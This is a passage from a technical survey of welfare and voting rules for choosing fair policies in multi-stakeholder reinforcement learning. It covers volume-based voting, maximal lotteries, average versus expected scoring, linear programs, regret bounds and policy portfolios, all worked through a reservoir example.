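Duplicates can also change the ranking under equal variance. Over A, B and C, it ranks C first, with 4.55 to B's 4.40. If C is listed twice, B comes first, by 4.56 to 4.51. Relative utilitarianism doesn't have this problem, because duplicates don't affect a range. To use the variance, someone must decide how finely to divide the policies, and there are infinitely many stochastic policies.

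### Voting by volume

Voting rules use only each stakeholder's order of preference, so they don't need a common scale. To apply rules such as the Borda count to infinitely many policies, Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting its members.

They describe each policy by its occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$, the share of time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. In models with discounting, earlier steps count for more. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope $\mathcal{O}$, a solid with flat faces that may have many dimensions. A stakeholder's value for a policy, as an average per step, is a linear function of its occupancy measure:

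$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

Each policy then has a rank between 0 and 1 for each stakeholder, which is the share of the polytope that the stakeholder finds no better than that policy:

$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of } \{d \in \mathcal{O} : \textstyle\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) \le V_i(\pi)\}}{\text{volume of } \mathcal{O}}.$$

Alamdari and colleagues adapt five rules to this setting:

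- Plurality chooses the policy that is best for the most stakeholders.
- Approval voting chooses the policy that the most stakeholders rank at or above a threshold $\alpha$.
- The Borda count adds up the ranks.
- Max-quantile maximizes the lowest rank that any stakeholder gives the policy.
- The proportional veto core gives every group a share of vetoes in proportion to its size. For example, 60% of the stakeholders can reject a policy if they all prefer more than 40% of the polytope to it.

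If the reservoir is modelled as a single state with the actions A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle with these policies at its corners and random choices between them everywhere else. A coin toss between B and C ranks at 0.70 for the farmers and 0.58 for the residents, so its Borda score is 1.28. B and C score 1.00 each, so the Borda rule places the coin toss above both. The normalized sum gives 1.00 to B, C and the coin toss.

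Adding D as a fourth action turns the triangle into a tetrahedron. Four of the rules then compare A and B as follows, with the winning score first:

| Rule | D = (5, 5) | D = (20, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B, by 1 to 0 | Tie at 0 |
| Approval, α = 0.6 | B, by 1 to 0 | A, by 1 to 0 |
| Borda count | B, by 1.00 to 0.35 | A, by 0.71 to 0.61 |
| Max-quantile | A, by 0.08 to 0 | B, by 0.06 to 0.01 |

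All four rules violate binary independence, and therefore Arrow's condition. The veto core gives a set of acceptable policies instead of a ranking, but that set also depends on D. The set includes the coin toss between B and C if D is (5, 5). If D is (20, 1), the farmers prefer 84% of the polytope to the coin toss, so they can reject it.

As with the ordinary Borda count, the four scoring rules satisfy contraction consistency if we calculate the volumes once, over all policies, but can violate it if we recalculate them whenever a policy becomes unavailable.

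Volume has the same problem with duplicate actions as variance. In the triangle, max-quantile chooses B with probability 0.46 and C otherwise. Adding a second action with exactly the same effects as C lowers the probability of B to 0.32. Policies that are good for the residents now fill more of the polytope, so a policy has to give them more to keep the same rank. The duplicate therefore changes what both stakeholders get, even though it makes no new outcome possible.

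Max-quantile does offer a guarantee, since Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every stakeholder ranks at $1/e$ (about 37%) or above. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass is one such policy, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. With one state and three actions, the guarantee is 4/9, and the best policy in the reservoir example reaches 0.65. A policy that everyone ranks at $q$ or above also gets at least $q$ times the highest possible Borda score, since that score can't exceed $n$.

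Some of the other rules are hard to compute. Finding the plurality winner, even approximately, is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every large instance in a reasonable time. Approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, and it is not known how hard the Borda count is to compute. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues could run all their voting rules in under ten minutes on a problem with 243 states, six actions and ten stakeholders.

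In that problem, a program monitors five warehouses but can inspect only one at a time. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and penalizes incidents on a randomly chosen scale. With five stakeholders who each care about a different warehouse, the Gini index of inequality was 0.44 under the sum and 0.29 under leximin, but about 0.02 under the Borda count and max-quantile.

Alamdari and colleagues calculated these figures after rescaling each stakeholder's values to run from 0 to 1, but applied the sum and leximin to the original values. The results therefore show how badly these two rules can do with arbitrary scales, but are not evidence that voting by volume is better than relative utilitarianism, which the experiment did not include.

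### Independence without transitivity

In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) keep Arrow's independence condition and give up transitivity. They consider mixtures of a finite number of options, such as lotteries or ways of dividing a budget. Independence requires that society's preferences among mixtures of some of the options depend only on individual preferences among those mixtures.

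One theorem assumes that preferences vary continuously, satisfy a convexity and a symmetry condition, and allow people to rank the options themselves in any order. With at least four options, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity are then compatible only if each person prefers whichever of two mixtures is more likely to give the option they like better when one option is drawn from each.

With at least five options, there is only one rule that satisfies all three conditions. Let $m(x,y)$ be the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Society prefers a mixture $p$ to a mixture $q$ if

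$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,m(x,y) > 0.$$

Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates who have to choose among four budget proposals, here called P, Q, R and S:

| Number of delegates | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 25 | P, Q, R, S |
| 20 | Q, P, R, S |
| 45 | R, P, S, Q |
| 10 | S, Q, R, P |

P beats Q by a margin of 40, Q beats R by 10, and R beats P by 10, so the majorities form a cycle. But a budget of one-sixth P, one-sixth Q and two-thirds R ties with each of these three proposals and beats S, and no other mixture beats it. A mixture that no other mixture beats is called a maximal lottery, and one always exists. Withdrawing S leaves the best mixture unchanged, so this method also satisfies contraction consistency.

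The method does not produce a ranking, so it isn't a welfare rule as defined earlier. Even one person's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose someone ranks four options a, b, c, d from best to worst. They prefer c to a lottery that gives a with probability 0.4 and d otherwise, because c is better 60% of the time. They prefer this first lottery to a second that gives b with probability 0.6 and d otherwise, because the first gives the better outcome 40% of the time and the second 36%. They prefer the second lottery to c, because it is better 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt reply that a best mixture exists anyway, so rational choice doesn't require transitivity.

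A more serious obstacle for value vectors is that stakeholders compare policies by expected total reward. The farmers value a coin toss between B and C at 6, so they prefer it to A, which gives them 4. According to Brandl and Brandt's theorem, they should be indifferent, because the coin toss is as likely to give them something worse than A as something better. The two ways of comparing mixtures agree only if each stakeholder assigns at most two values to the basic options. Brandl and Brandt's method then amounts to approval voting, in which each stakeholder approves the options with the higher value.

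The method also ignores how much stakeholders gain or lose. The farmers rank the reservoir policies B, A, C and the residents rank them C, A, B, so every majority margin is zero, and all three policies and every mixture of them tie. The coin toss between B and C ties with A, although both stakeholders have a higher expected value under the coin toss.

This way of comparing mixtures suits language models better, because a model that answers at random from a range of possible responses is itself a lottery. People who compare pairs of responses reveal which they prefer, but not by how much on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues contrast Swamy and colleagues (2024), who use maximal lotteries to train models on human feedback, with Zhong and colleagues (2024), who maximize the Nash product or the minimum. Maximal lotteries avoid the assumptions about scales that those rules need, but give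 no extra protection to someone with a great deal to lose. If 51 people slightly prefer one of two responses and 49 find it harmful, the maximal lottery always selects that response.

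## Using the rules to rank and choose policies

Scoring a policy's expected vector can give a different ranking from scoring each episode's totals and averaging the scores, as in the earlier coin toss between reservoir policies B and C. The sum gives the same ranking either way. For the other rules, the choice between these two methods also affects what neutrality means and how hard it is to find the best policy.

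### The average vector and the average score

Suppose one policy gives (9, 1) or (1, 9) with equal probability, and another always gives (4, 4). The first policy's expected vector is (5, 5).

| Rule | Score of the expected vector: random, constant | Average score of an episode: random, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |
| Maximin | 5, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 5, 4 | 3.4, 4 |
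| Nash product | 25, 16 | 9, 16 |

Fan and colleagues use the average score because they do not want to call a policy fair if it treats someone badly in every episode and only evens out over many episodes. In their example, a policy gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) otherwise. The geometric mean of its expected vector is 0.5, but the geometric mean of the vector in each episode is 0.

The opposite objection is that, for every rule except the sum, the average score violates weak Pareto for expected totals. In the table, both stakeholders expect 5 from the random policy and 4 from the constant one. If they care about their expected totals, both prefer the random policy, but the average score favours the constant one.

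Neutrality also means different things for expected vectors and for episodes. For expected vectors, it requires a tie between any two policies with the same expected totals. The random policy must then tie with one that always gives (5, 5) and with one that gives (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal probability. For episodes, neutrality requires only that two episodes with the same totals count as equally good. The three policies can then have different average scores, which under the Nash product are 9, 25 and 41.

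Anonymity makes (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good, so a policy that produces (9, 1) in every episode has the same average score as one that produces each vector half the time. Giving both stakeholders an equal chance of getting the 9 therefore doesn't raise a policy's average score.

Nakamura and Kaneko's rule does give credit for this. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but society's ranking by the product does not. The product is 9 for both (9, 1) and (1, 9), so the axioms would require any lottery between the two to rank equally with them. But an even lottery gives each person an expected value of 5, for a product of 25. One can defend this departure from expected utility by arguing that an equal chance is fairer than certain victory for either side.

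By Harsanyi's theorem, only weighted sums satisfy both these axioms and Pareto indifference for expected totals. Maximin, generalized Gini and the Nash product therefore violate the axioms when applied to the expected vector, and violate Pareto indifference when their scores are averaged over outcomes.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the average score when a single run matters most and the expected vector when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. This fits the earlier contrast between a single course of treatment and a reservoir that runs year after year.

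The average score has a further problem, which is that it depends on the numerical form of the rule. The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms all rank vectors in the same way, but their averages can rank policies differently. Compare an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9) with a constant (4, 4):

| Form of the Nash rule | Even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9) | Always (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
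| Product | 41 | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 4 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.2 | 2.8 |

All three averages still satisfy rescaling invariance, so that condition does not help us choose between them. The uniqueness theorem for the Nash product does not help either, because it determines only how the rule ranks vectors. Anyone who uses the average score must therefore also decide how much risk society should accept.

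### Training for one objective and testing for the other

Two papers from 2026 apply generalized Gini to expected returns, but one of them, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, trains its policies to maximize the average Gini score across episodes. The paper argues against Fan and colleagues' objective, as described earlier, and then adjusts an already trained policy by rewarding each action for how much it raises the Gini score of the totals so far. Over an episode, these increases add up to the final score, so maximizing their expected sum maximizes the average score, although the paper presents this as equivalent to maximizing the score of the expected vector.

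The equivalence holds if each policy always gives the same totals, but not in general. In the first table above, the constant policy would score higher in training, by 4 to 3.4. But the paper evaluates its programs by averaging the vectors first, and the random policy would score higher on that test, by 5 to 4.

Its experiments have mixed results. In one, a program harvests four crops that grow back at different rates. A standard program scored a total of 700, almost all from one crop. Adjusting it raised the total to 804, but the least harvested crop still contributed 0.03. A program trained on generalized Gini from the start scored 483 in total but 52 from its least harvested crop. The adjustment worked better in a task with two endangered species, where it raised the population of the rarer one.

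In the second paper, Siddique and colleagues state their objective in terms of expected returns. They say that Fan and colleagues do the same, but Fan and colleagues do the reverse. Readers who compare results from this literature should therefore check where each paper takes the average.

### Memory and difficulty

A policy that maximizes the average score may need to depend on earlier rewards. Suppose two stakeholders' totals before the last step are (10, 2) or (2, 10), with equal probability, and the policy has one more unit to give. If the Gini score puts a weight of 0.7 on the smaller total and 0.3 on the larger, giving the unit to whoever has less produces an average score of 5.1. A policy that ignores the earlier rewards averages 4.9, whichever stakeholder it chooses.

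This memory is unnecessary for achieving a given expected vector. Giving the unit to whoever has less and tossing a coin both lead to expected totals of (6.5, 6.5). In general, for any policy that depends on the full history, there is another that depends only on the current step and state and takes each action in each state just as often. The two policies therefore have the same expected vector.

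The average score is also much harder to maximize. Fan and colleagues prove this for the geometric mean using a program that hands out indivisible items one at a time. Each state is an item and each action gives it to a different person, so finding the best policy means finding the best way to divide the items. That problem is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution beyond some fixed level of accuracy unless P = NP.

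If the program uses the expected vector, it can assign an item by coin toss, which has the same effect on expected totals as cutting the item in half. The problem is then to allocate divisible goods, for which efficient methods exist.

### Finding the best policy

These methods search over occupancy measures, which voting by volume also uses. In a process with a fixed number of steps, let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the program is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Each stakeholder's expected total, $V_i(q)$, is again a linear function of these probabilities.

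The numbers $q_h(s,a)$ must be non-negative and consistent with the decision process. At the first step, the probabilities for each state must add up to its starting probability. After that, the probability of being in a state must match the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_{a} q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \sum_{b} P(s \mid s', b)\, q_{h-1}(s', b) \quad\text{for } h \ge 2.$$

These constraints are linear too. Once we have the best $q$, we get the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ by dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total probability of being in state $s$ at that step. The earlier example with about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies has only 200 variables $q_h(s,a)$.

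For maximin, Mandal and Gan add a variable $t$ and maximize it subject to

$$V_i(q) \ge t \quad\text{for every stakeholder } i.$$

The best $t$ is the highest possible minimum. The objective and all constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software can find it quickly. Maximizing the Nash product means maximizing $\sum_i \log V_i(q)$, which is nonlinear but concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

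Generalized Gini also leads to a linear program, because its score is the smallest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights. Mandal and Gan require $t$ to be at most each of these sums. Ten stakeholders then need 3,628,800 constraints, so the algorithm is meant to check only the one with the smallest sum. Mandal and Gan sort the values from best to worst to find it, but this gives the largest sum instead. For the vector (9, 2) and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their order gives 6.9, while sorting from worst to best gives the correct score of 4.1.

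It is also possible to avoid the long list altogether. The sum of the $k$ smallest values is

$$\max_{\lambda}\left(k\lambda - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\lambda - V_i, 0)\right),$$

and a generalized Gini score is a combination of such sums with non-negative weights $w_k - w_{k+1}$, where $w_{n+1}$ is zero. Writing the program this way takes only 110 extra variables and 100 extra constraints for ten stakeholders, apart from the requirement that some variables be non-negative.

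### Why the best policy may be random

With a single reward function, some deterministic policy is always among the best. With several stakeholders, a random policy can be strictly better if we score expected vectors. If the water authority can randomize between the reservoir policies, it should use only B and C, and the rules recommend the following:

| Rule | Best single policy | Best probability of B | Expected vector |
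|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | 1 | (9, 2) |
| Nash product | C | 0.45 | (5.70, 4.75) |
| Power mean, p = −1 | C | 0.41 | (5.44, 4.97) |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | C | 0.36 | (5.18, 5.18) |
| Maximin | A | 0.36 | (5.18, 5.18) |

Randomization removes some disagreements between rules. Among the three single policies, any one could win under some choice of generalized Gini weights. Among random policies, the generalized Gini rule chooses the same policy as maximin whenever the weight on the worse-off stakeholder is above 6/11 (about 0.55), and it chooses B whenever the weight is below 6/11. The exact weight therefore matters less, although the chosen policy changes abruptly at 6/11.

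For $n$ stakeholders, some best maximin policy randomizes in at most $n-1$ combinations of step and state. With two stakeholders, randomizing in one combination is enough, however long the episode is.

Randomization never improves the average score, because a random policy's average score is an average of the scores of deterministic policies and can't exceed the highest of them. An authority that considers it unacceptable to decide by lottery therefore has a reason to prefer the average score. Alternatively, it can keep the expected vector and allow only deterministic policies, but then it can't use the linear programs above, which rely on mixing policies freely.

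### What the best policy guarantees

As shown earlier, if a set of policies allows such mixing, the policy with the highest Nash product gives each of $n$ stakeholders at least $1/n$ of what they would get under any other policy in the set, including the maximin one. Mandal and Gan also show that the fraction $1/n$ can't be improved.

Their example has one state and two actions. With two stakeholders, suppose action a gives (0.0001, 1) and action b gives (0.01, 0.01):

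| Rule | Probability of a | Expected vector per step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | (0.01, 0.01) |
| Nash product | 0.5 | (0.00505, 0.505) |
| Sum | 1 | (0.0001, 1) |

Under the Nash product, the first stakeholder gets just over half of what they would get under maximin. If we replace 0.01 with a smaller number and 0.0001 with that number's square, we can bring the fraction as close to half as we like.

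In the example, the first stakeholder's loss allows the second to get about 50 times as much as under maximin. Maximin has no comparable guarantee relative to stakeholders' favourite policies. It leaves the second stakeholder with 0.01 when they could have had 1, to spare the first a loss of less than 0.01.

### Learning when the process is unknown

The programs above require the transition probabilities. Mandal and Gan also consider a program that has to learn them over $T$ episodes. Before each episode, it picks the most favourable transition probabilities that are plausible given the data so far, together with the policy that would be best if they were correct. It then follows that policy for one episode. If the policy does worse than expected, the new data correct the overestimate.

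Regret is the score lost while learning, measured as the difference between the best policy's score and the score of the policy used, summed over all episodes. In the following bounds, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. All the bounds omit constants, and the upper bounds also omit logarithmic factors.

| Objective | Upper bound | Lower bound | Upper bound divided by the highest possible score |
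|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ | $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Maximin, generalized Gini | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |

All the upper bounds grow with the square root of $T$, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. But the bounds for the Nash product also grow exponentially with the number of stakeholders, so it seems much harder to learn than the other rules.

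Most of this difference comes from the units. Rewards are at most 1, so each value is at most $H$, and the product can be as high as $H^n$. With ten steps and five stakeholders, that is 100,000, compared with 10 for maximin. The last column divides each bound by the highest possible score, and the Nash product's bound is then only $n$ times larger. The program behaves the same whether it maximizes the product, the product divided by $H^n$ or the geometric mean, because all three have the same best policy at every stage.

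The axioms determine the ranking of policies but not these numbers, so we can't use them to decide how to measure regret. Dividing by the highest possible score isn't neutral either. If each of the five stakeholders gets 3 out of a possible 10, the product is 243, or 0.24% of the maximum. A policy that reduces one stakeholder's value to zero then seems to lose only 0.24% of the maximum, but the loss is infinite if we measure it in logarithms. Reporting the stakeholders' values directly would be a more informative way to compare how quickly programs learn under different rules.

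For maximin, Mandal and Gan also study a weaker kind of regret, which adds up each stakeholder's value over all episodes before taking the minimum. Suppose the water authority alternates between policies B and C. The minimum is 2 in one year and 3 in the next, for an average of 2.5. Over the two years, the farmers get 12 and the residents 9, so the smaller total is 4.5 per year. The best maximin value is 5.18, so the loss per year is 2.68 under the original regret but 0.68 under the weaker one. For the weaker regret, they reduce the upper bound from $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ to $HS\sqrt{AT}$, provided there are not too many stakeholders. Their algorithm is a game in which one player chooses policies and an opponent puts more weight on stakeholders who have fallen behind.

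### When preferences change

So far, each stakeholder's reward function has stayed fixed. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) models an authority whose decisions influence what people want. In this model, the state is a profile of utility functions, and each action selects an alternative, such as a policy for the coming year. The alternative and the current profile determine the probability of each possible next profile. The authority's reward, $R(U,x)$, depends on the current profile $U$ and the alternative $x$.

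Each reward function ranks the alternatives in every profile, so it corresponds to a welfare rule. Kulkarni and Neth require this rule to satisfy weak Pareto, binary independence, anonymity and invariance under a common scale with separate shifts. They conclude that the reward must rank alternatives by the sum of people's utilities:

$$R(U,x) \ge R(U,y) \iff \sum_i U_i(x) \ge \sum_i U_i(y).$$

The result applies d'Aspremont and Gevers's characterization of the sum to rewards. It needs a small correction as stated, because weak Pareto also permits a reward that follows the sum but breaks ties in favour of the policy in force. Adding Pareto indifference excludes such a reward if there are at least three alternatives.

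The next step is less secure. Kulkarni and Neth assume that the authority maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, and they state that the reward has the form

$$R(U,x) = f\left(\sum_i U_i(x)\right)$$

for one increasing function $f$. But all their axioms concern rankings within a single profile, so $f$ could differ from one profile to another. For example, a reward equal to the sum plus a bonus for certain profiles satisfies every axiom.

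This freedom matters because a long-run policy chooses between profiles. Suppose a decision today determines whether people will have the preferences in profile $U$, where the best alternative has a total utility of 10, or those in $U'$, where the best total is 8. An authority that maximizes the sum steers people towards $U$. Now add 5 to one person's utilities throughout $U'$. Under the invariance condition, this is not a real change, and the ranking within $U'$ stays the same. But the best total there is now 13, so the authority steers people towards $U'$ instead. To justify a long-run policy, we would need to compare people's levels of welfare before and after their preferences change, and these axioms give no basis for that.

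Even with a single $f$, the ranking of policies depends on which $f$ is used. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy with totals of 1 this year and 25 next year beats one with totals of 10 in both years by 23.5 to 19 if $f$ is the total itself. If $f$ is the square root of the total, the steady policy wins by 6.0 to 5.5. Both policies are "long-run quasi-utilitarian" in Kulkarni and Neth's terminology, although choosing the first means accepting a terrible year for the sake of a good one.

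Kulkarni and Neth also point out that the best long-run policy may choose an alternative that everyone currently likes less than another. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, who introduced this kind of model, consider such a choice unacceptable for an organization. Kulkarni and Neth reply that the less popular alternative may lead to much better outcomes later.

Their reply is convincing if people have overlooked the later outcomes, for example if everyone opposes a year of repairs that will prevent a flood. It is less convincing if the later outcomes are better only because people will have learned to want something else. The authority would then be overruling everyone's present preferences for the sake of preferences it creates itself.

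### Choosing a policy without first choosing a rule

Most researchers in this field choose one welfare rule and then look for the best policy. Kim and colleagues instead compute a small portfolio of policies that covers every power mean with $p \le 1$, including the sum, the Nash product and maximin. For each $p$, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest possible score. Decision-makers can then compare how a few policies affect the stakeholders, which is easier than debating whether $p$ should be −1 or −2.

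The algorithm starts with the best policy for

$$p_0 = -\frac{\ln n}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

At this $p$, the power mean of any vector is at most $1/\alpha$ times its minimum. Since a power mean never falls below the minimum and never decreases as $p$ rises, the first policy is good enough for every $p$ below $p_0$, including maximin. The algorithm then searches for a higher $p$ up to which this policy is still good enough, adds the best policy for that $p$, and repeats until it reaches $p = 1$.

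The portfolio stays small because the highest possible score rises by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ between one policy and the next. If the largest possible reward is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the score can't rise by more than a factor of $\kappa$ in total. For example, when $\kappa$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, ten policies are enough for any number of stakeholders. Kim and colleagues needed only three policies for $\alpha = 0.6$ in their health programme example. The bound requires all rewards to be positive and becomes useless as the smallest reward approaches zero.

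For the reservoir, policy C alone achieves at least 75% of the highest score for every $p$. Its worst case is maximin, where it scores 3 and A scores 4. If the authority keeps both policies as options, the better of A and C achieves at least 91%, and the worst case is the sum. If the authority can randomize, the maximin mixture of B and C achieves at least 94% by itself. The authority may therefore not need to choose a value of $p$.

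Power means do not include most generalized Gini rules. To cover Gini rules, Siddique and colleagues train a single neural network that takes the Gini weights as an input, so users can change the weights after training. In three test environments, their method achieved higher Gini scores than earlier methods that learn many policies at once.

Siddique and colleagues base their approach on the claim that the best policy under any generalized Gini rule belongs to the convex coverage set, the set of policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives. The claim is true only if the set includes random mixtures of policies. If the authority must choose a single reservoir policy, A is best under maximin, but no weighted sum ranks A first, because B or C scores higher under every weighting. A program that kept only the winners of weighted sums would therefore discard A.

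A portfolio also depends on the stakeholders' units. If we again record the residents' values in hundreds of euros instead of thousands, the guarantee for C alone falls from 75% to 33%. The guarantee for A and C together falls from 91% to 44%, because B is now the best policy under maximin. An authority therefore still has to decide how to compare the farmers' values with the residents', even if its portfolio covers every $p$. If it is unsure about the comparison, it could compute portfolios for several plausible exchange rates and combine them.
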